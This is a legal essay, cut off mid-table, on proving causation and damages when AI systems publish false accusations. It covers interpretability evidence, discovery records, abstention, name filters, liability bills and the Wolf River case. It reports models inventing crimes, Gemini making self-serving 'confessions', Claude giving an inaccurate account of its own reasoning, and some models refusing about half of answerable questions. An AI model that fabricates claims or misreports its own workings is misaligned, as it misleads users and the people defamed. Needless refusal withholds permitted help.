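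*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a signal inside one model that reliably separated invented places such as "Norlandia" from real ones. But the signal made the model less likely to refuse and more likely to produce words that typically begin a made-up answer.

A plaintiff's lawyer could tell a jury that the software "knew" it was making things up. This argument doesn't help prove actual malice, because the knowledge has to belong to people at the company, but it might help prove negligence by undercutting a developer's claim that nothing could have distinguished a guess from a known fact.

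This research would be difficult to use in court to explain one sentence, however. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced the computation through a simplified replacement for the model, then tested their conclusions on the original. According to Anthropic, understanding a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. An AI Overview may depend on several web pages. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony consider whether others can test the method and how often it is wrong. An expert would struggle to give an error rate for an explanation of a single accusation.

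### Proving the developer's decision

Courts accept clinical trials as evidence that a drug causes a side effect even when nobody understands the chemistry. Similarly, an expert could run a model many times with and without one of the developer's choices, such as an instruction to always give an answer, and compare how often it produces accusations. This would show whether the choice made accusations more likely, without anyone having to trace a circuit in the model.

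Ordinary documents may be enough. If a launch memo shows that managers saw high error rates for questions about private individuals and went ahead anyway, a jury can understand it without an explanation of neural networks. Haynes Boone notes that Walters offered no deposition testimony or documents to show negligence.

Comparing a search summary with the pages it cites can show whether the software added something those pages don't say. The Munich judges made this comparison and did not have to establish how the model produced its sentences, but they also did not have to find the defendant at fault. Wolf River could make the same comparison in Minnesota. Even if the company showed that the software added the lawsuit, it would still have to show that a reasonable company would have checked for such additions.

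The internal process matters more when the parties disagree about whether the developer intended the result. Starbuck alleges political bias, citing as evidence that Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused to argue that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, "should be put to death for offending people". That is a single comparison, and the complaint doesn't give the exact prompt about Starbuck. A better test would ask the model the same questions hundreds of times about many people on both sides of politics, changing only the name. Even a clear difference would show only that the outputs were biased. To prove that someone at Google intended the bias, Starbuck would need the company's training instructions and internal messages.

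### The chatbot as a witness

Starbuck regards some of Gemini's output as a confession. His complaint quotes an output attributing the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Another output described Google's main motive as silencing a critic. Gemini also generated the figure of 2,843,917 recipients and a claim that it had tried to alert Google to the problem.

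Google asked the court to disregard the bias statement as the product of manipulative prompts. Adams refused because at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor, as she had with the number of recipients. She would not rule out that the software "can review and understand its own programming and design" and that its statement about them was accurate. She said the court could reconsider the statement once discovery had shown how Starbuck obtained it.

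This extends the benefit of the doubt very far, and a federal judge might well have extended it less. In *Thele v. Google*, a privacy case about Gemini decided the same month, a California federal court required plaintiffs to allege what the tool had done with their data, not only what it could do, according to Inside Class Actions. That ruling concerned the right to sue in federal court, so it doesn't contradict Adams, but the court was much less willing to accept allegations of mere possibility.

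Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the supposed admissions "red herrings". He doesn't think an AI's statements about the facts or the law are admissions by its developer, or even evidence of what the facts and the law are. Calvert also sounds skeptical, asking in his title what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". An informer is useful because he was in a position to learn something, and the complaint doesn't explain how Gemini could have learned what Google's executives wanted.

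Starbuck's own complaint provides the best reason to doubt the outputs that help him. Bard generated a statement that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck", which the complaint says is false. On August 14, 2025, Gemma generated an accusation of sexual abuse against him, then a statement that it had fabricated the accusation, and later another accusation. Starbuck therefore needs some independent reason to believe the particular outputs that help him, even though Adams is right that software that generates falsehoods can also generate truths.

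Research gives little support for relying on a model's account of how it produced an output. When Anthropic examined how Claude added 36 and 59, it found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, Claude's explanation included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

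Models have some ability to report on themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this by inserting the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything. Models could sometimes detect the insertion and name the concept. The experiment needed this method because conversation alone can't distinguish a genuine report from an invented one, and Starbuck has only conversations. His outputs also go well beyond internal states to executives' motives and the number of people who received certain answers, which a model could report reliably only if it had access to the relevant company records.

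A model can generate an exact figure like 2,843,917 as easily as a round number, so the figure's precision doesn't show that it came from a count. Google's engineers can establish whether Gemini had any connection to usage records when it produced the figure, which is worthless as evidence if there was no connection.

A user who presses a model for a confession is also likely to get one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that people rating a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, and developers use such ratings in training. The more firmly a prompt suggests that Google targeted Starbuck, the weaker Gemini's agreement is as evidence.

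The rules of evidence will cause Starbuck trouble at trial. A party's own statements, and those of its employees about their work, are usually admissible against it, but these rules were written for human speakers. A separate federal rule, which Delaware's largely matches, lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results. Starbuck would have difficulty showing that Gemini describes Google accurately. He can still use the outputs to prove what Gemini displayed and to justify asking Google for the real number.

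### The records that would settle the origin

In discovery, a plaintiff should ask the developer for specific records, because a request for everything about the model is likely to lead to a long dispute over trade secrets.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The full prompt and earlier conversation, with any account information the software used | Whether the user suggested the accusation, and whether personalization affected the answer |
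| System instructions, the hidden text that a developer adds to each prompt | Whether the developer told the model to answer, hedge or decline |
| Exact model version and the dates of updates | Which model an expert should test |
| Sampling settings, including the temperature and any stored random seed | How much chance contributed |
| Retrieved pages, as the software copied them into the prompt | Whether the model invented the accusation, confused two people or misread a source |
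| Filter history | When the company blocked a statement, and whether it later removed the block |

The software generates its random choices from a number called the random seed. With the seed and all the other inputs, an engineer may be able to recreate the answer exactly, though rounding differences can still prevent an exact match. If the developer never stored the seed, an expert can use the remaining records to estimate how often the accusation appears, which is usually more informative than one exact copy.

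For a plaintiff with earlier complaints, the filter history may be the most valuable item. Suppose Google blocked the claim about Keene's life sentence in June 2025 and an engineer removed the block the following spring. The record could show who removed it and what reason they gave.

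## Whether more care would have prevented the statement

A careless developer can still argue that the model would have produced the accusation anyway. The plaintiff then has to name a precaution the developer omitted and show that it probably would have prevented the accusation in any wording. Showing that it would have prevented the exact sentence is not enough, because a model writes each answer afresh and almost any change to the software would have produced a different sentence.

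### Fault and cause as separate questions

Ordinary negligence law treats whether the defendant was careless and whether more care would have prevented the harm as separate questions. In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain fell into the water and drowned while his wife ran for a rope. The barge carried no life buoys, and a jury could consider that careless, but a federal appeals court ruled for the railroad because the jury could only guess whether a buoy would have saved him.

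Product liability law also requires the defect to have caused the harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this requirement to language models, arguing that a developer is liable in defamation if publication "was the result of a defective product design".

Defamation courts seldom discuss separately whether more care would have prevented the statement, because with a newspaper the answer is usually obvious. If a reporter skipped a phone call that would have exposed the error, making the call would presumably have led the editor to drop the story. If the person on the phone would have told the same lie, the call would have made no difference, but few cases depend on that. A publisher that knows a statement is false can always prevent it by not printing it. Where the law doesn't require fault, as in England or for a German injunction, the question doesn't arise.

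Whether more care would have prevented a false statement is harder to avoid asking when a language model generated it, because nobody at the company approves each sentence and many precautions only lower the odds of an error. Adams let Starbuck's complaint stand even though it didn't explain how Google could have fixed its software, but Starbuck will probably need an explanation by trial.

Some precautions would have worked almost automatically, so the plaintiff wouldn't need statistics.

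| Case | Precaution the plaintiff could name | Would it have stopped the accusation? |
|---|---|---|
| Walters | Refuse to summarize a document the software has not opened | Almost certainly |
| Wolf River | Compare accusations with the cited pages | Probably, if none of the pages mentioned the lawsuit |
| Battle | Check that two sources describe the same person | Probably, since the first names and careers differ |
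| Grybniak | Check who made each allegation | Uncertain, since the sources did describe a fraud allegation |
| Keene, June 2026 | Block the life-sentence claim after his complaints | Probably, if the block recognized rewordings |

Of the five plaintiffs, Walters may have had the best argument that more care would have prevented the statement, but he never made it. Riehl's version of ChatGPT couldn't open links, so a rule against summarizing linked pages it couldn't read would have prevented the accusation. Quinn Emanuel now advises developers to take a milder precaution and warn users when a model can't access the information they asked for.

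### Checking an answer against its sources

Giving a model the right documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. An article in the magazine of the Dallas Bar Association (2026) cites a Stanford University study in which legal research tools that draw on a database of documents still produced false outputs almost 20 percent of the time. To do better, a developer has to add a check after the model writes its answer.

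Researchers have built such checks. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) describes one by Li and colleagues (2024) that looks for sources after the answer is written and regenerates the answer until citations support every statement. OpenAI's expert testified in the Walters case that checking each answer as it appears isn't feasible. This testimony is more convincing for a chatbot answering from its training than for a search summary, where the software has already retrieved the pages. Google could also limit the check to accusations against named people, which would reduce the extra computing and delay.

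A check of this kind will miss a false accusation if the cited page contains the same error, and it may miss a mix-up between two people if it tests each sentence separately. Every statement in Bing's summary of the two Battles had a source, so the software would also have to check whether the sources were about the same man.

Google can measure how much a check would reduce false accusations in AI Overviews, but outsiders mostly can't. Wolf River should ask for any such tests in discovery, including tests of features that Google considered and rejected.

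### Declining to answer

A developer can also make its model decline to answer when it doesn't know enough. This precaution has the best evidence behind it, though little of that evidence is about people.

In the most relevant test, Monperrus, a computer scientist in Sweden, asked models for a biography of himself and checked the answers from memory. He isn't widely known and has no known namesakes. Of the 33 models in his ranking, 13 made no false statements and one made at least ten. The errors included invented awards, wrong universities and a wrong birth date. None of the errors he lists is an accusation of a crime.

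Newer models sometimes made more errors than older ones from the same company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made none, while its later Gemini 3 Pro preview made four. OpenAI's GPT-5 made none, and GPT-5.1 made two. A plaintiff could argue that the company already had a safer design. But the evidence is weak because Monperrus used one prompt about one person, collected mostly one answer per model, and tested the models through developer interfaces instead of the apps most people use.

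*KGHaluBench* (2026) covers many more subjects. Two models it tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly, so their knowledge was about equal. Llama gave false answers to 30 percent of the questions and Gemma to 58.67 percent. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31 percent and Gemma less than 3 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-oss-20B each declined about half the questions or more, which is far too often for them to be very useful.

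Instructing a model to abstain can be enough to prevent unsupported answers. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such instructions eliminated unsupported answers in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the models also refused 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

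A developer can vary the level of caution by topic. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a method that, without changing the model, estimates its confidence in an answer and withholds the answer if the estimate falls below an adjustable threshold. The developer could set a low threshold for film trivia and a high one for criminal records. This weakens the objection that caution would ruin the product, because most refusals would occur where a mistake does the most damage.

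Published error rates measure different things, so lawyers should be careful with them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong guesses when a model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 68 percent of the questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest (an invented figure). Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, but it gives false answers to only 16 percent of all questions. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. So Google, the defendant in most of the pending American suits, evidently knows how to build a model that is less likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

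### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to produce certain names. *3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood is the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT's answers had falsely described as having been imprisoned. Turley is an American law professor. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had linked him to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened and cited a *Washington Post* article in support.

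An Ars Technica report by Benj Edwards, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that interrupts the model's output before the user receives it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed his explanation as speculation. In a comment on that article, Edwards dated the filter to April 2023, after OpenAI settled with Hood.

If Edwards is right about the date, OpenAI could already block names when ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters on May 3, 2023. This would help a plaintiff who had already complained, but it doesn't help Walters much, because OpenAI had no reason to block his name before anyone complained. Inside the ChatGPT app, the filter would have stopped the accusation almost every time, a far larger effect than we could expect from any of the methods for declining questions.

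The filter also blocked unrelated uses of ChatGPT. In tests by 404 Media, typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the exchange, even mid-conversation. TechRound reports that users couldn't finish unrelated tasks when a blocked name appeared in their text. David Mayer is a common name, and nobody who had it could use it in ChatGPT until OpenAI removed the block. The filter also hurt Hood, since users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he had helped expose the bribery scandal.

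The block was also too narrow. Willison notes that it affected only the consumer apps, not the API that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A false accusation could still have reached readers through those products.

OpenAI's filter therefore proves that blocking was technically possible, but a plaintiff shouldn't rely on it for more than that. A jury deciding whether the company was negligent would weigh the overblocking heavily. A block on one accusation against one person would be much easier to defend as a reasonable precaution, if it worked.

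### Catching a known falsehood in new words

Blocking a specific accusation requires detecting it even when it is reworded. Monperrus tested a similar task by giving several models his list of known falsehoods to find in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5 percent of them, and about 99 percent of the matches it reported were correct. GPT-4o-mini found 34 percent, and three-quarters of the matches it reported were wrong.

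This evidence suggests that a developer with a good model could check new answers against the complaints it has accepted and catch about seven in eight repetitions. Keene could cite this figure to argue that Google would probably have stopped the June 2026 statement if it had run such a check. Google could answer that Monperrus used a short list about one man, whereas a search engine would have to compare every answer with a huge file of complaints. But the software would only have to check the entries for people named in the answer.

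The check does nothing for accusations that nobody has reported, which may include the story about Starbuck and the shooting.

### From error rates to a probability

When a precaution only lowers the error rate, the plaintiff needs some way to connect the lower rate to one statement. Let *r₀* be the rate of false outputs without the precaution and *r₁* the rate with it. The share that the precaution would have avoided is:

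share avoided = (*r₀* − *r₁*) / *r₀*

The rates in this table are invented.

| False outputs per 1,000 answers, without the precaution | With the precaution | Share avoided | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75% | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | No, exactly even |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | No |

If nothing distinguishes the plaintiff's case from other cases of false output, the probability that the precaution would have prevented the accusation equals the share of false outputs it would have prevented overall. To meet the civil standard of proof, the plaintiff must then show that the precaution would have cut false outputs by more than half.

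Courts reached the same threshold in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. If people exposed to a chemical develop a disease at *RR* times the usual rate, the probability that the exposure caused one exposed person's illness is 1 − 1/*RR*, which passes 50 percent only when *RR* is greater than 2. In 1995, when *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to a federal appeals court, the judges held that families suing over an anti-nausea drug had to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In a defamation claim, omitting the precaution corresponds to the exposure, and *RR* equals *r₀*/*r₁*.

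Real improvements have reduced errors by more than half in some cases and by less than half in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares two new models with their predecessor on prompts chosen to provoke errors. The stronger model, Sol, reduced factual errors by roughly 60 percent on all three sets of prompts. The cheaper one, Luna, reduced them by over 60 percent on medical, legal and financial questions, but by only about 30 percent on the other two sets. The gap between Llama and Gemma in *KGHaluBench* is 49 percent.

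None of these numbers shows the effect of a particular precaution that a company failed to take. The *KGHaluBench* figure compares different companies' models, and OpenAI's compares a model with later ones that the company may not have been able to build sooner. OpenAI also warns that its test rates don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though she can use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

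A proper test would run the same model with and without the precaution. At the rates in the first row, the expert would expect 40 false outputs in 10,000 answers without the precaution and 10 in 10,000 with it. The ratio is 4, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8, so even a test of this size would barely establish that omitting the precaution doubles the rate of false outputs.

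#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the precaution helps everyone equally. Suppose it prevents every invented accusation but no mix-ups, and inventions make up one in four false outputs. The precaution then reduces false outputs by 25 percent overall, but it would certainly have prevented the accusation against a plaintiff who can show that it was invented. Luna's results illustrate the problem, since whether the reduction exceeds half depends on which set of prompts best matches the plaintiff's. Tracing where a statement came from can therefore matter a great deal, even when the plaintiff doesn't need to show the full mechanism.

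This calculation also assumes that the precaution creates no new errors. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the resulting share can understate the true probability of causation. For example, an update might eliminate all four false outputs in 1,000 answers but introduce three new ones. The rate would fall by only a quarter, even though the update would have spared all four original victims. This could well happen when a developer replaces a model that confuses two men named Battle with one that confuses two other people.

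Randomness complicates this argument. If an accusation appears in 4 of 1,000 answers, running the same software again would avoid it 996 times in 1,000. A plaintiff could then claim that any change, even an extra comma in the hidden instructions, would probably have prevented the statement. That can't be what the law means by a cause. Comparing the rates before and after a change deals with this problem, because adding the comma leaves the rate at 4 in 1,000. New errors should count in the plaintiff's favor only if the change made this accusation less likely.

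The more-likely-than-not standard is also open to the objection that it is unfair. A developer that omits a precaution that would have prevented 40 percent of false statements would never pay damages, although the omission caused the injuries of four in ten victims, while a developer that omits one that would have prevented 60 percent would pay every victim. A company could even skip three precautions that each remove 40 percent of the remaining errors and avoid liability if the court considered each one separately. Together they would have prevented 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, of the errors, so the plaintiff should ask the court to consider them together. Some American courts award a share of the damages when a doctor's negligence reduced a patient's chance of recovery, but they have mostly limited that approach to medical cases.

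The doubling test is reasonable when the only evidence is a pair of error rates. Not every plaintiff should have to meet it, because a log, a cited page or an earlier complaint may provide much more information about the particular accusation.

### Rules that ease the burden

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from an accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and the English judges didn't make him prove what the warehouse workers had done wrong. The doctrine generally applies when that kind of accident ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence and the defendant controlled what caused it.

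Res ipsa loquitur fits hallucinations poorly. If every available model can hallucinate, as OpenAI's expert testified, one false output is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. The user's prompt also makes it harder to say who controlled the output. The inference of carelessness is stronger in narrower cases, such as when a summary claims that a page reports a crime but the page doesn't mention one, or when a false statement reappears after the company promised to fix it. The inference wouldn't help a public figure, who has to prove actual malice.

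Burden shifting is more promising, because a court can apply it after the plaintiff has proved fault. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had violated California law by providing neither a lifeguard nor a sign warning that there was none. Nobody saw what happened. The state's highest court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that kept no record of the prompts, the retrieved pages or the filter settings is in a similar position, because careful record-keeping would have supplied the evidence that the plaintiff lacks.

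The federal appeals court that decided *Grimstad* also became more generous to plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a navy hospital had told a woman to take double the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a particular harm, and that harm follows, a jury may infer that the negligence was the cause. On that reasoning, if a developer removed a filter against invented criminal convictions and its model then invented one, that would be enough for the question of causation to go to a jury.

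Neither case was about speech. *Gertz* bars liability without fault, so a rule that presumed negligence from a false output would be open to a constitutional challenge. Shifting only the burden of proof on causation is safer, because the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company was careless.

Disclosure is a less drastic remedy than strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues in a one-page case for strict liability that "victims can't prove what they can't see" because the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. This overstates the problem in the United States, where plaintiffs can obtain records of those choices through discovery. The proposal covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't apply to defamation.

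### The European directives

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with common rules for fault-based claims. It would have required courts to presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

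National law would have decided which kinds of damage counted, so a claim for lost reputation could have qualified. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, after governments failed to agree on it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that enter the market or go into service after December 8, 2026. It expressly covers software, including software supplied free of charge, and the injured person doesn't have to prove fault.

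Its rules of evidence would suit a victim of a false output well. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A claimant can't prove a defect just by pointing to a better version that came out later, which would limit the use of comparisons like OpenAI's.

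However, the directive doesn't compensate for lost reputation. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like Wolf River couldn't recover for its lost contracts even if the directive covered them.

The directive could cover a narrow set of losses, because personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" and compensation extends to losses that result from such an injury. Someone who became clinically depressed after reading an invented accusation might recover therapy costs and wages lost to the illness. The directive would still not cover income lost because clients believed the accusation and left, since that loss results from damage to the claimant's reputation and not from the illness. The claimant would also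 have to persuade a court that a false sentence makes a product unsafe, because the directive defines a defect as a lack of safety. National defamation law remains available alongside the directive, so the Munich publishers can still rely on it.

### The American bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, a pending US Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". Its definitions include companies as possible claimants, but its list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A company like Wolf River might therefore be unable to use it.

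The bill would still require plaintiffs to prove causation but would make it easier. A plaintiff alleging a defective design would ordinarily have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the developer's lack of care was a proximate cause of the harm. But a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. This rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur* and would lead to the same argument about whether hallucinations ordinarily result from a defect.

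Two other provisions would help defamation plaintiffs. One would give them four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, whereas defamation claims usually expire after one to three years. The other would stop developers from using their terms and conditions to waive rights or restrict where people sue, which might have kept Battle's claim against Microsoft out of arbitration.

The bill may not cover false outputs. Its findings describe it as creating liability "without implicating expressive speech", and developers sued for defamation would quote that line. Even if Congress deleted that line, the First Amendment would probably still require public figures to prove actual malice.

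The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterward. The senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it had not advanced by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act had not advanced either. It would give some developers immunity from civil suits if they met certain conditions.

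Later proposals have mostly concerned other dangers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March discussion draft that would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and change Section 230. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing, Hawley promised a bill on AI systems that hack computers, and the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

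A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as draft legislation. The victim of a false output is usually a third party, since someone else typed the prompt, but the draft focuses on harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users.

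A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would designate the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product in a state that adopted the bill, but a defamed person would still need that state's product liability law to treat damage to reputation as an injury.

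## Linking the statement to reputational and financial harm

A plaintiff who traces a false accusation to a developer's carelessness still has to show that the accusation caused harm. Walters conceded that ChatGPT's answer had caused him none. Most of the other plaintiffs describe real losses, but these are hard to link to the accusation because people rarely explain why they avoid someone, and a business can lose a contract for many ordinary reasons.

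### Kinds of damages and their causal tests

American courts treat different harms differently.

| Kind of damages | What they pay for | What the plaintiff must prove about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Special | A specific financial loss, such as a canceled contract | The statement was a substantial factor in the loss |
| General | Lower standing among other people | The plaintiff's reputation suffered because of the statement |
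| Presumed | The same loss of standing | Nothing, if the law allows the presumption |
| Emotional distress | Fear, humiliation or anguish | The publication caused the distress |
| Punitive | No loss, because they punish the defendant | No separate loss, but usually actual malice or worse |

Section 622A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets the test for special damages. A defamatory statement is a legal cause of a financial loss if it was a substantial factor in bringing about the loss and no other legal rule relieves the publisher of liability. The statement doesn't have to be the only factor. For example, a homeowner might cancel a job because the contractor is a little expensive and she read an accusation of fraud against it in an AI Overview. If she would have accepted the price without the accusation, the accusation also passes the but-for test.

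The two tests give different results when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own. If a competitor had also offered her the same work at half the price, she would have canceled with or without the overview, so the overview would not be a but-for cause. Under the Restatement, a jury may still treat it as a substantial factor, but only if the accusation played a part in her decision.

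### When American law presumes harm

The common law presumed that a libel had damaged the plaintiff's reputation, because people who think less of someone seldom say so. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court restricted that presumption. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a Leninist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that a private plaintiff had to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages. A plaintiff who proved only negligence could recover for "actual injury" supported by evidence.

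Actual injury is broader than financial loss. It includes damage to a person's standing in the community, humiliation and mental suffering. No witness has to put a dollar value on these harms. For example, a neighbor's testimony that people stopped greeting a contractor is evidence of actual injury to the contractor.

Eleven years later, the Court allowed the presumption again for private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency told five subscribers that a Vermont contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The agency relied on a 17-year-old high school student to read the state's bankruptcy filings, and the student had attributed a former employee's petition to the company. The contractor's president learned about the report from the company's bank.

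A jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court sided with the contractor. The justices in the majority did not consider the confidential credit report a matter of public concern, so the First Amendment didn't require proof of actual malice. The lead opinion noted that the five subscribers had agreed not to pass the report on.

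The student's mistake closely resembles the mix-ups in AI Overviews, and a plaintiff would also compare an answer sent to one user with a report sent to five subscribers. But to make the statement look private, the plaintiff has to emphasize how few people saw it, which gives the jury a reason to award very little.

Wolf River would probably have trouble relying on *Greenmoss*. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019) that private plaintiffs can't recover presumed damages for statements on a matter of public concern without proving actual malice. An attorney general's lawsuit over deceptive sales to homeowners looks like a matter of public concern, and Google's search results are available to anyone.

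Public figures must prove actual malice to win at all, so relying on presumed harm adds no further obstacle for them. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene's amended complaint contains a single claim, for defamation per se, which covers accusations so grave that state law presumes harm. If Keene proves actual malice, he may not have to identify anyone who refused to work with him. A private plaintiff who can prove only negligence, such as a house painter, would have to identify the customers he lost.

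### England's serious harm threshold

English law used to presume damage from any libel. Since the Defamation Act 2013, a statement isn't defamatory unless it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business has to show actual or likely serious financial loss. Most Australian states have had a similar threshold since 2021.

The UK Supreme Court explained the test in *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019). Bruno Lachaux had sued several publishers over articles reporting his former wife's allegations that he was violent and had abducted their son. The Supreme Court required proof of the statement's actual or probable effect, rejecting the Court of Appeal's view that it was enough for such words to tend to do serious harm.

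Lachaux won without needing many witnesses to testify that they had shunned him. The judges could infer serious harm from the gravity of the accusations, the size of the readership, and the likelihood that some readers knew him or would meet him later. A person suing over an AI Overview could ask for the same inference, but would need some evidence of how many people saw the overview. If the only known reader was a friend who doubted the statement, the claim would probably fail.

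English law is more generous than American law to plaintiffs when others have published the same accusation. *Associated Newspapers v. Dingle* (1964) established that a defendant can't use those other publications to reduce the damage attributed to its own, and the *Lachaux* court also applied this rule to serious harm. An American developer can argue that earlier coverage had already ruined the plaintiff's reputation.

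### Wolf River and the lawsuit Minnesota never filed

Four friends founded Wolf River Electric in 2014, and it became Minnesota's largest solar contractor, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company's original complaint, filed with its *Summons* (2025), states that employees discovered the false outputs around September 2, 2024. An AI Overview stated that, according to recent news reports, the state attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices, including high-pressure tactics and hidden fees, although the attorney general had never sued the company.

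The overview cited four sources:

- an article in the *Minnesota Star Tribune* about hidden fees for solar customers;
- a customer's review on Angie's List;
- an April 2022 announcement by the attorney general of a lawsuit against other solar businesses and lenders;
- a report on that lawsuit by the radio station KROC.

Wolf River was not among the ten defendants listed in the announcement, and it says neither the announcement nor the KROC report mentions it. The *Star Tribune* article does mention it, although PPC Land says none of the sources do. A search page among the company's exhibits quotes the article describing a man who contacted Wolf River because it advertised heavily on his favorite radio station. The article therefore put the company's name near an account of hidden fees and real lawsuits, which may be how Google's software combined them.

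Google's autocomplete also suggested searches about a lawsuit to people who typed the company's name. Each suggestion led to a slightly different accusation.

| Suggested search, after the company's name | What the AI Overview stated |
|---|---|
| "lawsuit" | The attorney general sued it in 2022, along with other solar companies |
| "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | The state sued it as a lender and won judgments returning over $300,000 to consumers |
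| "lawsuit update today" | The 2022 case was still going on |
| "company legit lawsuit" | The authorities were investigating its business practices |
| "sued by Attorney General" | The state sued it in March 2024 over hidden fees and inflated prices |

The last version seems to draw on another real case, which the attorney general brought in March 2024 against four solar lenders, but Wolf River doesn't lend money.

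Wolf River quotes Google's explanation that autocomplete reflects real searches. This suggests that other people were looking for a lawsuit, and so probably saw the overviews. But it doesn't show why they were looking, and they might have read an earlier overview, heard a rumor or seen news about the real cases. The help page that Wolf River attached also lists the user's own past searches as an influence, but Wolf River left that part out of the quotation in its complaint. Employees who kept checking for the false lawsuit may have made the suggestion more likely to appear on their own screens.

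Some overviews also advised readers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River Electric alleges that several customers did. One overview carried the notice "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional", but only readers who clicked "Show more" could see it.

#### The customers who left

The complaint describes four lost customers, all within nine days in March 2025.

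| Date | Value | What the customer reportedly said | What Google could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | $39,680 contract | "Lawsuits" came up when he googled the company | He didn't mention the attorney general, and search results also listed a small-claims case that Wolf River itself had filed |
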